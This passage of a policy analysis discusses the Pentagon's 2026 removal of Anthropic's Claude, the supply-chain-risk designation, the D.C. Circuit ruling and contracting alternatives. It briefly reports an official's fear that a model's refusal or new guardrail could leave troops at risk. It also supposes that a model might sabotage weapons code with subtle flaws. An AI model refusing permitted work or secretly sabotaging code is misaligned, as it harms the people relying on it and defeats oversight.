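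Bargaining did not immediately produce a replacement for Claude, and sources disagreed about how hard the switch would be. A source close to Palantir, the company that put Claude into the military's Maven targeting and intelligence system, said it was "simple to swap out the models," according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. A former defense official told the BBC that removing a tool so deeply built into other systems would be painful, as reported in 吳 (2026), *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*, a Taiwanese news report based on the BBC's. Both can be right, because installing a model may take little time, but people then have to test it on their own work and rebuild the procedures they had designed around the old one.

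In September, as the last classified work was moving off Claude, officials described early use of models adapted for the military, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). By October 5, the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and moved to other models, according to a BBC article that Prensa Libre republished as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Several sources told the BBC that the military was still using Claude at the start of October, including in operations against Iran.

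The slow handover supports one of the Pentagon's worries. In the podcast Ma describes, Michael said he had feared that a refusal or a new guardrail might leave troops at risk in the next operation. This is a good reason to keep at least two suppliers on every classified network. The Pentagon could have arranged that through ordinary purchases, and a second supplier would have been just as useful if Anthropic had accepted every term.

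### The fear that any licence restriction risks exclusion

For more than thirty years Congress has told agencies to buy commercial products where practicable, because they are usually cheaper and quicker to get than custom ones. Companies normally sell these products on their standard terms, plus the clauses federal law requires. TechNet argued that the Pentagon had turned a disagreement about those terms into a national security finding. The associations wrote that if an agency can do this, technology companies may decide that selling to the government is not worth the risk.

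The D.C. Circuit's September ruling strengthened the four associations' case. CCIA, one of the four, wrote in October that the court had turned FASCSA into "a potentially coercive mechanism for federal procurement." It objected that the court had treated openly stated licence terms like hostile acts. Seventeen former officials from both parties then urged the court to reconsider and warned that its ruling would "threaten all defense contractors," as Vincent reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (2026).

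Nearly all software comes with restrictions. A licence may limit the number of users or forbid the customer from reverse-engineering the program. Many of these are only promises by the customer and probably fall outside even the majority's definition of a supply chain risk.

Other restrictions are built into the program. A mapping program, for example, might accept 500 users and lock out the next one until the customer pays more. The supplier deliberately designed the program to deny a function, so this limit arguably fits the majority's reading. The Pentagon would still have to find that the risk was significant and that an exclusion was necessary for national security. That would be absurd for most user limits, but not if the program guided rescue helicopters and the customer could not buy more licences at night.

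The risk falls mainly on companies whose products enforce limits that matter to the military, which includes every large AI developer. The associations are therefore wrong if they mean that every licence term now puts a supplier in serious danger. A supplier may recover quickly from losing one contract, but one that the Pentagon labels a security risk could lose other customers too, so even a small chance of exclusion can affect negotiations.

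The biggest AI companies have shown no sign of the predicted retreat from government work. Google, OpenAI and xAI all stayed or expanded after March, but they had more to gain than most because they were taking over Anthropic's work. A smaller company deciding whether to enter the market would not have had that incentive, and people might not notice if it stayed away.

The associations also argued that the designation violates their members' own free speech rights, because it forces them to alter "expressive" products by removing Claude. This argument is much weaker than Anthropic's retaliation claim, because a buyer can normally decide what goes into the products it orders, and a contractor that replaces one language model with another is not obviously making a statement.

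### Restricted software inside other companies' products

The best practical argument for the designation is that the Pentagon could cancel its $200 million agreement with Anthropic and still depend on a system whose licence forbade certain lawful uses. Much of the Pentagon's use of Claude came through companies such as Palantir, which had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy in their own contracts with Anthropic. The Pentagon could not renegotiate those contracts itself because it was not a party to them.

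If a subcontractor builds a language model into a small part of a planning system, the Pentagon might discover the model's restrictions only when somebody needs a forbidden function. A military buyer therefore has a legitimate interest in controlling which restricted products reach it through its suppliers.

Congress wrote both exclusion laws to let the Pentagon keep a supplier out of subcontracts as well as prime contracts. In September the D.C. Circuit identified the risk as Claude's continued use "by the Department or its contractors," so ending one direct contract would have addressed only part of it.

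The Pentagon could have controlled its contractors' products through ordinary contract requirements. It could have required that every model Palantir used in Maven be available for all lawful uses, and Palantir could then have obtained new terms from Anthropic or changed models. For other contractors, it could have written a standard clause requiring them to disclose any usage limits in the software they supply and to replace products whose limits were unacceptable. That clause would also have covered restrictions from other suppliers, which a ban on Anthropic does not.

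Contracting officers would have needed time to add the clause to thousands of contracts, and some contractors would have asked for more money to redesign their products. But the designation did not avoid that work, because the March memorandum also told officials to put the ban into "all current and future contracts." It mainly let them apply one decision everywhere instead of judging each use of Claude separately. That helps if some uses are dangerous and hard to find, but it also removes Claude from systems where its limits would never matter.

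The argument about licence restrictions is weaker when contractors use Claude only as a tool. Once an engineer has checked code that Claude wrote and installed it in a radar, Anthropic's usage policy cannot prevent the military from using the radar on a mission. The argument therefore doesn't explain why the contractor should stop using Claude to write the code.

A fear of sabotage might justify stopping engineers from using the model to write code for weapons and intelligence systems, since it could insert a subtle flaw that they miss. But under the government's concession about general licences, the Section 3252 designation did not restrict this practice. The government's lawyers were describing the designation's limits and did not say the practice was safe. Even so, if the Pentagon really expected sabotage, that code would be one of the first things it needed to protect.
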